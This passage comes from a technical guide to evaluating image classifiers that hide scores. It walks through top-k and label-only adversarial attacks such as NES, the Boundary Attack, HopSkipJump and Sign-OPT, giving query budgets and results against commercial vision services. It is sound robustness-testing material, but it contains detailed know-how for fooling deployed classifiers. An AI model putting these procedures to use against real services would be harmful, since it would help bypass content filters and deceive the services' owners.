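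Ilyas and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that the more adversarial an image is, the more likely its noisy copies are to be adversarial too. With k = 1, the average over those copies is the share that keep the target label.

The tester needs to choose the noise level carefully. Ilyas and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.001. On a 299-by-299 colour picture, that noise has a total ℓ2 length of about 0.3, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the decision boundary. If the boundary is locally flat, the noise typically moves a copy only about 0.0006 towards or away from it. If the picture is much further from the boundary than that, all 50 copies will get the same answer. The tester should then try stronger noise, or move the picture closer to the boundary, before concluding that the interface leaks no information.

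### What the attacks cost on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues tested the top-k attack on the same ImageNet network as the full-score and label-only attacks, again with random target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The top-k and label-only attacks both used k = 1, the hardest case. The last two columns below are calculated from their settings.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Median divided by that |
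|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 231 |
| Top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | 992 |
| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million | 2,500 | 1,080 |

The label-only row comes from 100 images, and the other two rows come from 1,000. With 100 images, the margin of error on a 90 percent success rate is about 6 points, so the difference between 90 and 93.6 percent may be due to chance.

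When the interface returns the target's score, each of the 50 NES probes (25 directions, forwards and backwards) takes one query, so a gradient estimate takes 50. Without a score, the attacker has to send 50 noisy copies of each probe, which raises the total to 2,500. Dividing the median query counts by these figures shows that the two restricted attacks each needed roughly a thousand gradient estimates. Hiding the last score made the attack take 54 times as many queries, almost entirely because of the 50 copies.

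Hiding every score except the top one raised the median number of queries by a factor of only 4.3, and some of that increase may come from the attack's settings. Reducing the allowed distance from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of at most 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries, about twice the median for the full-score attack. An attacker could reduce the distance faster at the start, when the picture still looks a lot like a rabbit.

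The label-only attack wastes even more queries. At 2,500 queries each, those 450 rounds use 1.1 million, and the early rounds probably achieve little, because the model labels every noisy copy of an obvious rabbit "rabbit" and the estimated gradient is zero. An attacker could find the distance at which the label changes, to within 0.001, in about nine queries by repeatedly halving the interval.

Sending 50 copies of each probe is also a poor use of queries once the picture has reached the boundary. An estimate built from 25 random directions is always a combination of those directions, however accurately the attacker measures each one. In 268,203 dimensions, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.01 at best, where 1 means the same direction. Spending the same 2,500 queries on 2,500 different directions, with one label for each, would raise the similarity to about 0.08 for a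 picture on a locally flat boundary. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

### Ten scores compared with one

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, tested a top-10 interface. The attack succeeded on 95.5 percent of 1,000 images, with an average of 104,342 queries and a limit of one million. The later version's median for k = 1 was 49,624, so an attacker who sees ten scores seems to need about twice as many queries as one who sees a single score, which makes no sense.

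The 2017 figure is a mean and the 2018 figure is a median. A few very long attacks can raise the mean far above the median. For example, the full-score attack had a mean of 24,780 queries in the 2017 version and a median of 11,550 in the 2018 version, with the same success rate. The attack's settings may also have changed between versions.

Comparing each restricted attack with the full-score attack from the same version is safer. The top-10 attack's mean query count was 4.2 times that of the full-score attack, and the top-1 attack's median was 4.3 times the full-score median. This suggests that returning one score instead of ten made little difference to this attack. A proper test would run the same code on the same images with several values of k, and report both the mean and the median.

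### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

The best-known test of a real top-k service made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog. The service was harder to attack than the ImageNet network because it returned up to ten labels, the number varied from picture to picture, the scores did not add up to one, and Google had not published the full set of labels. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photo of a dog and used the method for top-k scores, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" a score of 91 percent and "dog like mammal" 87 percent. "Snow" was third with 84 percent, and none of the skiing labels remained.

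LabSix announced the result in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) and included it in the 2018 paper. It proves that a targeted attack on a commercial top-k service was possible, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate or query count. Google may also have changed the model in the roughly nine years since.

The evidence for untargeted attacks on the same service is slightly better. The 2017 version also describes an attack on a picture of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among all labels that meant something like "gun" until none of them appeared. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly lowered the highest score among the original top three labels. It removed all three from the results for 70 percent of its test images within 5,000 queries, compared with 25 percent for an earlier attack.

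Both papers needed their own definition of success, because changing the top label may mean very little on a service like this. *Guessing Smart* (2018) notes that Google Cloud Vision has many nearly redundant labels, so an attack could count as successful for replacing one word for a dog with another. The paper therefore lets the attacker define success by any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the first label is a breed of cat. A label-only attack can then treat the whole service as a yes-or-no classifier.

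### Newer tests

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for top-k scores, the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Suya's group tried to improve on it by adapting the Square attack to start from an image of the target class. They tested both in a targeted setting where the model returned only the top label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted Square attack did much better than the NES attack as the number of queries grew, but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which doesn't use the score.

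An attacker can always ignore the scores and run a label-only attack, so the result shows only that attacks on top-k scores are underdeveloped. Suya and colleagues mention that at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20 percent of the time, while full-score attacks almost always succeeded. They expect good top-k attacks to beat the label-only rate. Anyone testing a top-k interface should also run a label-only attack and report the lower of the two query counts.

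The term "top-k attack" can also cause confusion. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes all the top K predictions rather than only the first. This goal is harder and could matter to someone attacking a search engine that shows several results. But the attack requires the scores of all classes, so its results do not measure how well a shortened list protects a classifier.

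Several tests from 2025 and 2026 did use commercial services that return lists:

- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked the image-labelling services of Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu. Their untargeted attack uses only the top label and needed about 10 to 20 queries, where the strongest earlier attack needed tens or hundreds.
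- *GreedyPixel* (2025) attacked Google's and Amazon's services with at most 400 queries, changing fewer than 50 pixels but by any amount. It lowered the score of the correct label, sometimes to zero, which may mean that the label had dropped off the list. The paper shows examples and gives no success rate.
- *DP-TRAE* (2025) tried to change the top three categories that Baidu's service returned, and succeeded on 92 percent of 50 images. It began with changes computed on a model whose workings the attacker could see, and many of the pictures fooled Baidu before the attack had used all its queries.
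- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also prepared its pictures on another model before sending 60 of them to Baidu. It counted how often the correct label lost first place and, more strictly, how often it left the top five.

These attacks are good evidence that a short list does not protect a service from untargeted attacks. The attack that Liu and colleagues report is especially hard to defend against because it needs only 10 to 20 queries, and many ordinary customers will send more than that. But none of the four tests aimed for a chosen label, and none compared different values of k. For targeted attacks on top-k output, the 2018 experiments and the comparison by Suya and colleagues are still the main evidence.

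### Choosing k

A larger k lets an attacker target more classes with an ordinary attack, starting with those that the classifier most easily confuses with the true one. With k = 2, an attacker who wants the cat photo classified as "fox" can see the fox score from the beginning, whereas with k = 1 the attacker has to start from a photo of a fox. Suya and colleagues mention that the image-recognition company Clarifai returns scores for up to 200 classes, which could include many plausible targets.

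A larger k makes the early part of the attack easier for an attacker who starts from a picture of the target class, because with k = 10 the target label can fall to tenth place and still appear in the output. The attacker still has to raise it to first place by the end. With k = 1, every picture the attack accepts already has the target label, so an attacker who runs out of queries still has a picture that works, although the change may be easy to see. This may be why seeing ten scores seems to have helped attackers so little.

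How much a top-k output reveals depends on the number of classes as well as on k. If a content filter has two classes, "allowed" and "banned", returning the top label with its score reveals both scores, because they sum to one. The factor of 4.3 between full scores and a single score comes from a classifier with 1,000 classes, and there would be no difference for a two-class filter. To withhold information, the provider of such a filter has to round, alter or remove the score.

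A ranked list of ten labels gives an attacker more information than a single label, even without scores. The attacker can see each time the target label moves up the list, which can happen far from the boundary where it becomes the top label. Ilyas and colleagues designed their crude score to use this information, but they published label-only results only for k = 1. It is unknown how many fewer queries an attack would need with a ranked list of five or ten labels, and the figure of 2.7 million queries is not an estimate for such lists.

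Many services list every label whose score is above some threshold, rather than a fixed number k. If the caller can set that threshold, as on Amazon's service, hiding the scores would achieve little. The caller could send the same picture with the threshold at 50 percent, then at 25 or 75 depending on whether the label appeared, and so on. Seven queries would recover the score to within one percentage point. A provider who removes scores from such an interface also needs to fix the threshold. Even then, an attacker who sees a label appear or disappear learns that its score has just crossed the threshold.

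## Testing label-only output by following the decision boundary

The label-only attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 sends 50 noisy copies of every probe. An attacker who first moves to the decision boundary doesn't need these copies. About half of all small random changes at the boundary switch the label, so even one query per change gives the attacker information.

Two well-known attacks work this way. The Boundary Attack takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original. HopSkipJump uses the labels around one boundary point to estimate which way the boundary faces, and then takes a much longer step. Both need to know only whether the label is still wrong (or still the chosen one, in a targeted attack).

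### How the Boundary Attack moves

Brendel and colleagues start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original. For an untargeted attack on a cat photo, random pixel values will do, and the attacker draws new ones until the classifier returns something other than "cat". A targeted attacker who wants "fox" starts from a photo of a fox. The attack then repeats the following steps:

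1. Add random noise to the current picture, and adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the cat photo as before. Query it.
2. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the cat photo and query again.
3. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new picture. If either query returned "cat", go back to the previous one.

The sideways and inward steps each have their own size, set as a fraction of the remaining distance to the original picture. If the current picture is 50 away from the original in ℓ2 and the sideways fraction is 1 percent, the sideways noise has a length of 0.5. The steps therefore get shorter as the picture gets closer to the original.

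The attacker also adjusts both fractions during the attack, using only the labels. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the label wrong. If the share is well below half, the step is long enough for the boundary to bend away, so the attacker shortens it. If the share is close to half or higher, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker likewise shortens the inward step when too few moves succeed and lengthens it when too many do.

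When the attack reaches the point on a flat boundary nearest to the original, every other picture at the same distance from the original lies on the "cat" side, so sideways steps fail however short they are. The steps shrink towards zero, and the attack stops.

### Small changes, many queries

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with white-box attacks, which use the model's weights to compute its gradient. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the change each attack needed on 250 ImageNet pictures. The paper reports squared distances per pixel value, and converting them to ℓ2 sizes assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that pictures have each network's standard size.

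| Network | DeepFool (white-box) | Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The label-only Boundary Attack came within 12 to 24 percent of DeepFool. It did better than the Carlini and Wagner attack, but that attack ran at its default settings, so the result doesn't show that labels are better than gradients. In the targeted test on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack needed a change about 30 percent larger than Carlini and Wagner's. Hiding the scores and weights did not stop an attacker with enough queries from finding nearby adversarial examples.

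On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per picture over 20 pictures, and each forward pass is one query. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each.

A practical attack needs fewer than 1.2 million queries, because that figure counts queries until the attack stops improving. A change of 0.12 spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture averages less than a tenth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the last part of the attack refines a change that nobody could see. In a targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and worked towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, a human viewer would clearly see a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled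 the picture "dalmatian".

### A defence that spoils the scores

Defensive distillation is a useful test because it makes a network's scores nearly worthless to an attacker without hiding them. It uses a "temperature", a number by which the network divides its logits before turning them into probabilities. The owner trains one network at a high temperature $T$, trains a second to reproduce its outputs at the same temperature, and then runs the second at a temperature of 1. Its logits are then about $T$ times too large. If $T$ is 10, a gap of 3 between the top two logits becomes 30, and the top score differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion.

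This defence flattened the scores without moving the decision boundary much. It cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner raised it back to almost 100 percent by attacking the logits directly.

The Boundary Attack uses only labels, not logits. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class comes first, so the temperature doesn't affect the attack. Brendel and colleagues found adversarial examples only 8 percent farther from the original on distilled networks than on ordinary ones for MNIST, and about 50 percent farther for CIFAR-10. They call these sizes "fairly similar", which is generous for CIFAR-10, although the larger change still averages less than one brightness level per value. The extra distance may also reflect ordinary variation between two separately trained networks.

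For a provider, distillation is similar to rounding every confident score to 1.00. An evaluation that used only gradients or scores would have made both look almost perfectly secure.

### The test on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned scores, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. They cropped each picture to a square, shrank it to 100 by 100 pixels, and counted the attack as successful if Clarifai returned a different name or none at all.

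The results were weaker than on ImageNet. For a few pictures, including Shell and SAP logos, the squared change per pixel value was around $10^{-7}$, as small as in the laboratory tests. For most, it was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the typical pixel value changed by about 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 256, or 100 to 300 times as much as in the best cases. Brendel and colleagues describe some results as slightly noisy and most as close to indistinguishable from the original.

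The paper shows five pictures for each model but gives neither a success rate nor the number of queries. It is therefore good evidence that label-only attacks can work on a commercial service, but not of how often they do. The paper also doesn't explain why Clarifai was harder to attack. The boundaries could be farther away, or the attack could have stopped too early. A tester whose attack on a real service produces large changes to the image should continue with more queries before concluding that the service is robust.

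### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack gets little out of most of its queries. If a random step brings back the label "cat", the attacker returns to the previous picture and forgets about it, although the failure shows that "cat" lies in that direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, works in rounds:

1. **Find the boundary.** Blend the current wrong-label picture with the original, half and half, and query the result. If the label is still wrong, continue with the half of the line nearer the original, and otherwise with the other half. Repeat until the interval is tiny.
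2. **Estimate the direction.** Query many random small changes around the boundary point, and combine the answers into one direction that leads away from "cat".
3. **Step.** Move in that direction by the current distance to the original divided by $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of the round. If this brings back the label "cat", halve the step and try again.

The step temporarily moves the picture farther from the original but deeper into the wrong-label region, so the next search can bring it back along a different line, usually to a boundary point closer to the original.

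The direction estimate is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $x$ is the boundary point, each $u_b$ is a random unit vector, $\delta$ is the length of the probe, and $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The formula resembles the NES estimate for score-based attacks, but weights each direction by +1 or −1 instead of by a difference between scores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the average of this estimate points in the true direction as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, if $x$ is exactly on the boundary.

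In practice, $x$ always ends up slightly on the wrong-label side. Most probes then come back as +1, and those votes mostly add up random directions. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average vote $\bar\phi$, which the paper calls a baseline:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

Suppose 70 of 100 probes return a wrong label. Subtracting the average vote, 0.4, gives each of those 70 directions a weight of 0.6 and each of the other 30 a weight of −1.4. The rarer answer gets more weight per probe, so the weights sum to zero. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that this reduces the noise in the estimate once the split is more uneven than chance would produce, which for 100 probes means roughly 55 to 45.

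A version for ℓ∞ keeps only the sign of each entry in the estimate, and limits each pixel's change instead of blending two pictures.

### What 1,000 queries buy

Two settings determine how many rounds an attacker can run with a given number of queries. The search in each round stops when the interval is $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, $d$ is 150,528 and the interval is about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries to reach by repeated halving. Round $t$ also uses $100\sqrt t$ probes, a number that grows because the estimate must be more accurate as the attack closes in.

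| Round | Search queries | Probes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 126 |
| 2 | 26 | 141 | 293 |
| 3 | 26 | 173 | 492 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 718 |
| 5 | 26 | 224 | 968 |

The step needs at least one more query in each round, and the attacker also has to find a starting picture. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five rounds, 5,000 queries about 16, and 20,000 queries about 42.

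Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran both attacks on a ResNet-50 network with 100 ImageNet pictures from ten classes. The next table gives the median ℓ2 distances for each attack.

| Queries | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted | Boundary Attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 71.99 | 87.49 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 31.95 | 38.79 | 82.91 |
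| 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 10.95 | 40.92 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was 9.75, so its success rate at that limit was 50 percent. The Boundary Attack's median was 36.86. Dividing these distances by 388, the square root of the number of pixel values (150,528), gives the typical change to one value. On a scale of 0 to 255, this is about 6 brightness levels for HopSkipJump and 24 for the Boundary Attack. By 20,000 queries, the typical change falls to about half a level for HopSkipJump and 2 levels for the Boundary Attack.

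HopSkipJump's advantage over the Boundary Attack is largest when the attacker can make few queries. A provider who tested a label-only service with 5,000 Boundary Attack queries would have found a median change of 21 levels and might have called the service safe. HopSkipJump reduced the median change to below 2 levels with the same number of queries.

Even HopSkipJump's changes to the picture are far from the smallest possible after 20,000 queries. Their median of 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that the Boundary Attack eventually reached on a ResNet-50, though the two papers used different pictures and possibly different weights. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright call their untargeted results after 10,000 to 15,000 queries comparable with white-box attacks, but the white-box figures are for targeted attacks, which need larger changes.

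The published distances also depend a lot on the test. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against a vision transformer. In untargeted attacks, the average distance was 37.8 after 1,000 queries and 9.0 after 5,000, about four times the medians in the table. The difference must come partly from the network and partly from using averages, which a few pictures with large distances can raise. Anyone who quotes 9.75 as the distance reachable with 1,000 queries should say which network and pictures it comes from.

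Rate limits do little to slow these attacks. Most of HopSkipJump's queries come in batches of independent queries, which an attacker can send at the same time. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours.

### Labels compared with scores at the boundary

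At the decision boundary, a yes-or-no answer reveals almost as much as an exact score. One can derive this for a flat boundary, where the only thing to learn is the direction perpendicular to it.

Let $n$ be the unit vector in that direction, and let $a_b=u_b\cdot n$ be the component of a random unit probe $u_b$ along it. In $d$ dimensions, $a_b$ has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ it is close to normally distributed, so its mean absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.

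With labels only, the attacker learns the sign of each $a_b$ and adds up $\sum_b \mathrm{sign}(a_b)\,u_b$. The part of this sum along $n$ is $\sum_b|a_b|$, which is about $B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. Its total length is about $\sqrt B$, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another. Dividing the two gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction:

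$$\cos\theta_{\text{labels}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}$$

With exact scores, the attacker can compare each probe's score with the score at the centre. The difference is proportional to $a_b$ itself, so the attacker can add up $\sum_b a_b u_b$. The part along $n$ is $\sum_b a_b^2$, or about $B/d$, and the total length is about $\sqrt{B/d}$. The cosine is therefore

$$\cos\theta_{\text{scores}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{B}{d}}$$

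The two are equal when the label-only attacker uses $\pi/2$ times as many probes, for example 157 instead of the 100 needed with scores. Both formulas hold only while $B$ is much smaller than $d$, which is always true for pictures of this size and realistic budgets.

Exact scores add so little because nearly all random probes are almost parallel to the boundary. The scores show which probes point slightly more directly across it, so the attacker can give those more weight. But the attacker mainly needs to know which side of the boundary each probe is on, and the label already gives that.

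Ma and colleagues prove an exact version of the label formula for Sign-OPT, an attack that searches for the shortest direction to the boundary. For perpendicular random probes, the average cosine is

$$\sqrt B\;\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $d$, this becomes $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$. They also show that the best estimate from exact values is the projection of the true direction onto the space that the probes span, which gives $\sqrt{B/d}$.

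With 100 probes on a 224-by-224 picture, the cosine is 0.021 for labels and 0.026 for scores, so both estimated directions are more than 88 degrees off. The attack can still use them because they are much better than a single random direction, whose average absolute cosine is only 0.002, about a tenth of the label estimate's. If a flat boundary is a distance $h$ from the original, a straight line with cosine $c$ reaches it after a distance of $h/c$. With $h$ at 0.12, that distance is 58 for the random direction and 6 for the label estimate.

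Far from the boundary, an attacker can tell which way to move from scores but not from labels. At the boundary, an attacker without scores needs about 57 percent more probes to estimate the direction equally well. Most of the protection from hiding scores must therefore come from making it harder to reach the boundary and return to it, but these searches take only 130 of the 968 queries in HopSkipJump's first five rounds.

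The ratio of 1.6 compares the value of single probes, so it doesn't estimate how many more queries a label-only attack needs in total. It leaves out that a score-based attacker can start at the original photo, needs no picture of the target class, and can use random searches that don't estimate a direction.

### Missing the boundary

The calculation also assumes that the picture is exactly on the boundary. HopSkipJump's settings keep the error small. After the search, the picture's distance from the boundary is at most $d^{-3/2}$ times its distance to the original. The probes have a length of $1/d$ times the distance to the original, so a typical probe moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by the same amount as this maximum error.

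In that worst case, about 84 percent of probes return a wrong label. Extending the flat-boundary calculation implies that an attacker without the baseline would need 2.7 times as many probes as on the boundary itself, while an attacker with it would need only 1.45 times as many. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found the same pattern when they compared estimates with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 network. They tested five probe lengths, from a hundredth of their recommended length to a hundred times it. The recommended length gave the highest average cosine, and the baseline helped most when the length was badly chosen.

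(Their appendix makes the recommended length ten times as large as the main text does. *PopSkipJump* (2021), an adaptation of the attack to classifiers with randomised labels, restates the smaller value. A tester should check which one a given implementation uses.)

If the picture is 10 away from the original, a probe has an ℓ2 length of 0.00007 and changes each pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. A commercial service that accepts ordinary image files rounds every value to one of 256 levels, which wipes out nearly all of the probe. HopSkipJump may then fail with its default settings for a reason unrelated to the output format. A tester has to use much longer probes or attack a local copy of the model that accepts unrounded numbers.

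### Where the boundary bends

The flat-boundary calculation leaves out curvature, which causes more errors as probes get longer. If the boundary curves, a long probe can end up on the "cat" side even though its direction is good, and its vote is then wrong. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's bound on this error grows with the square of the probe length, which is why they make the probes so short. Curvature also limits the steps between rounds, because the estimated direction describes the boundary only near the point where the attacker measured it.

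Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured the boundary's curvature during attacks by fitting a circle to it between successive points. On ImageNet, the boundary curved gently in untargeted attacks, with a fitted radius typically about 0.9 to 2.4 times the distance between the attacker's picture and the original. It curved more sharply in targeted attacks, where the radius was only about 1/26 to 1/9 of that distance. (These figures assume that the logarithms Sun reports are natural.) The results are a rough guide, because the comparison used 50 pairs of pictures and each circle describes a single two-dimensional slice of a space with 150,528 dimensions. They suggest that treating the boundary as flat is reasonable for untargeted attacks but inaccurate for targeted ones, except over short distances.

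A flatter boundary doesn't make a classifier easier to fool. Sun found that networks trained on adversarial examples have boundaries with lower curvature. A label-only attacker should get better direction estimates on such a network, but the boundary is also farther from the original images, and that distance matters more than the better estimates.

HopSkipJump, the label-only attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, succeeded on only 11 percent of pictures after 50,000 queries against an adversarially trained MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. BIM, a white-box attack, succeeded on 7.4 percent. Against a distilled MNIST network with the same limit, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86 percent with 1,000 queries and 99 percent with 50,000. Testing with labels alone thus distinguished a defence that moves the decision boundary from one that only hides it.

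HopSkipJump can work on a model that has no gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright built an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so its output changes only in jumps. With the cut-off between black and white at 0.1, about 96 percent of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original images after 1,000 queries. With the cut-off at 0.5, a typical pixel must change by at least 0.4 before it flips between black and white. The median distance then reached 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000.

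### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. In the ImageNet table, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 queries to reduce the targeted change to 10.95, slightly larger than the untargeted change after 1,000 queries. The gap is smaller on classifiers with fewer classes. At 20,000 queries, the median targeted change was 13 times the untargeted one on ImageNet (1,000 classes), about 5 times on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 1.6 times on CIFAR-10 (10 classes). A provider whose classifier has ten classes shouldn't rely on ImageNet figures for targeted attacks.

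Under an ℓ∞ limit, HopSkipJump's median targeted change on ImageNet fell from 0.219 at 5,000 queries to 0.091 at 20,000. If that trend continued, the change would reach 0.05 at around 50,000 queries. The 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries at that limit, on a different network. The 50,000 figure is an extrapolation, but it is about 50 times lower, as one would expect from dropping the 50 copies of each probe.

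The starting picture matters more in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same picture, it ended at two different adversarial examples at similar distances, so a bad start did little harm. A targeted attack starts from a photo of the chosen class, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warn that it can get stuck at a poor solution near that photo. A tester should try several starting photos, keep the best result, and count the queries from every run.

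The choice of target class can also make a result look better than it is. Ma and colleagues used the next class in ImageNet's numbering as the target, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright chose it at random. Neighbouring classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog. This may be why HopSkipJump's average targeted distance after 5,000 queries was 23.9 on the vision transformer, well below the 38.8 median on ResNet-50, even though the vision transformer was harder to fool with untargeted attacks.

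More recent tests confirm that small query budgets rarely suffice. *GuidedRay* uses HopSkipJump as a baseline in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with random targets and one starting photo for each. HopSkipJump's success rate was 18.3 percent after 1,000 queries and 35.5 percent after 5,000. The limit was an ℓ∞ change of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is easy to see. The paper's own attack, which builds on the direction search RayS, reached 40.2 percent.

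On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, HopSkipJump's success rate against an ordinary network rose from 8.7 percent at 1,000 queries to 51.8 percent at 5,000. Against an adversarially trained network, it rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 percent. Both networks returned only labels, so the difference came from training. Label-only output alone was not enough to protect the ordinary network. GuidedRay reached 5.7 percent on the adversarially trained network, so HopSkipJump's figure somewhat overstates the protection from adversarial training.

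### Newer attacks on the same principle

Several later attacks keep HopSkipJump's direction estimate but change how they use it. *CGBA* (2023) replaces the straight-line search with a search along a semicircle. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the estimated direction, and its diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, its closest point to the original lies on the semicircle, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The attacker can therefore find that point by binary search without knowing how the line is tilted.

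Searching along a semicircle works best when the boundary is nearly flat, as in untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Sun replaced the semicircle with a path that allows for curvature. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the average distance from the original image was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for the targeted version of CGBA. A change of 62.8 still averages about 41 brightness levels per pixel value, so the better path made little difference with that many queries.

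Liu and colleagues argue that these attacks still use too many queries to estimate directions, and that most start from a poor direction because they choose it at random. Their untargeted attack computes a starting direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original picture, which takes no queries. One of HopSkipJump's binary searches takes 26 queries at its default precision, although 7 would locate the boundary to within 1 percent of the length of the line being searched. HopSkipJump has not finished its first round after 100 queries, so a service that withstands it for that long has passed a very easy test.

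## Testing label-only output by searching for the shortest direction

HopSkipJump moves a picture along the decision boundary. An attacker can instead keep the original picture fixed and look for the direction in which the label changes soonest. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced this idea in an attack called OPT. For an original picture $x_0$ with label $y_0$, they give every direction $\theta$ a length:

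$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\;c\Big(x_0+\lambda\tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y_0\Big\}$$

$g(\theta)$ is the distance the input has to move in direction $\theta$ before the classifier returns a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose. The direction with the smallest $g(\theta)$ leads to the nearest adversarial example.

If the boundary is a flat wall 3 units away, $g$ is 3 for the direction straight at the wall and 6 for a direction 60 degrees off. A small change in direction usually changes $g$ only slightly, whereas the label stays the same until the input crosses the boundary. OPT therefore turns a series of yes-or-no answers into a quantity that usually varies continuously, which the attacker can minimise with the same finite-difference methods that work on scores. It also works on models whose outputs only change in jumps, such as the gradient-boosted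 decision trees that Cheng and colleagues attacked.

### One value of g takes a whole binary search

The interface doesn't return $g$, so the attacker has to measure it. Suppose the label is right at the original picture and wrong at a distance of 10. Finding the crossing to within 0.001 by repeated halving takes 14 queries. The attacker needs that precision because it then turns the direction slightly, measures $g$ again, and subtracts. If the turn changes $g$ by 0.01, an error of 0.01 in either measurement would hide the difference.

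Trying 200 random turns this way takes about 2,800 queries and gives one estimate of which way to turn. The first measurement can take more queries than later ones, because the label may change back and forth along the same line. Halving finds one of these changes, but not necessarily the nearest, so OPT starts with a finer scan along the line.

### Sign-OPT asks only whether a turn helps

*SIGN-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of queries needed for each turn to one. Say the label changes at a distance of 10 in the current direction. The attacker turns slightly, goes exactly 10 units in the new direction, and queries the picture there. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in the new direction, so the turn helped. If the label is still "cat", the boundary is farther away.

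The attacker tries $Q$ random turns $u_q$ and combines the answers:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q$$

The sign is −1 for a turn that helped and +1 for one that didn't, so the sum points towards longer distances. The attacker therefore moves $\theta$ the opposite way. Sign-OPT uses $Q=200$. It starts from the best of 100 random directions, or of 100 pictures from the target class, and chooses each step's length by trying several. After each step, it measures the new $g$ with one binary search.

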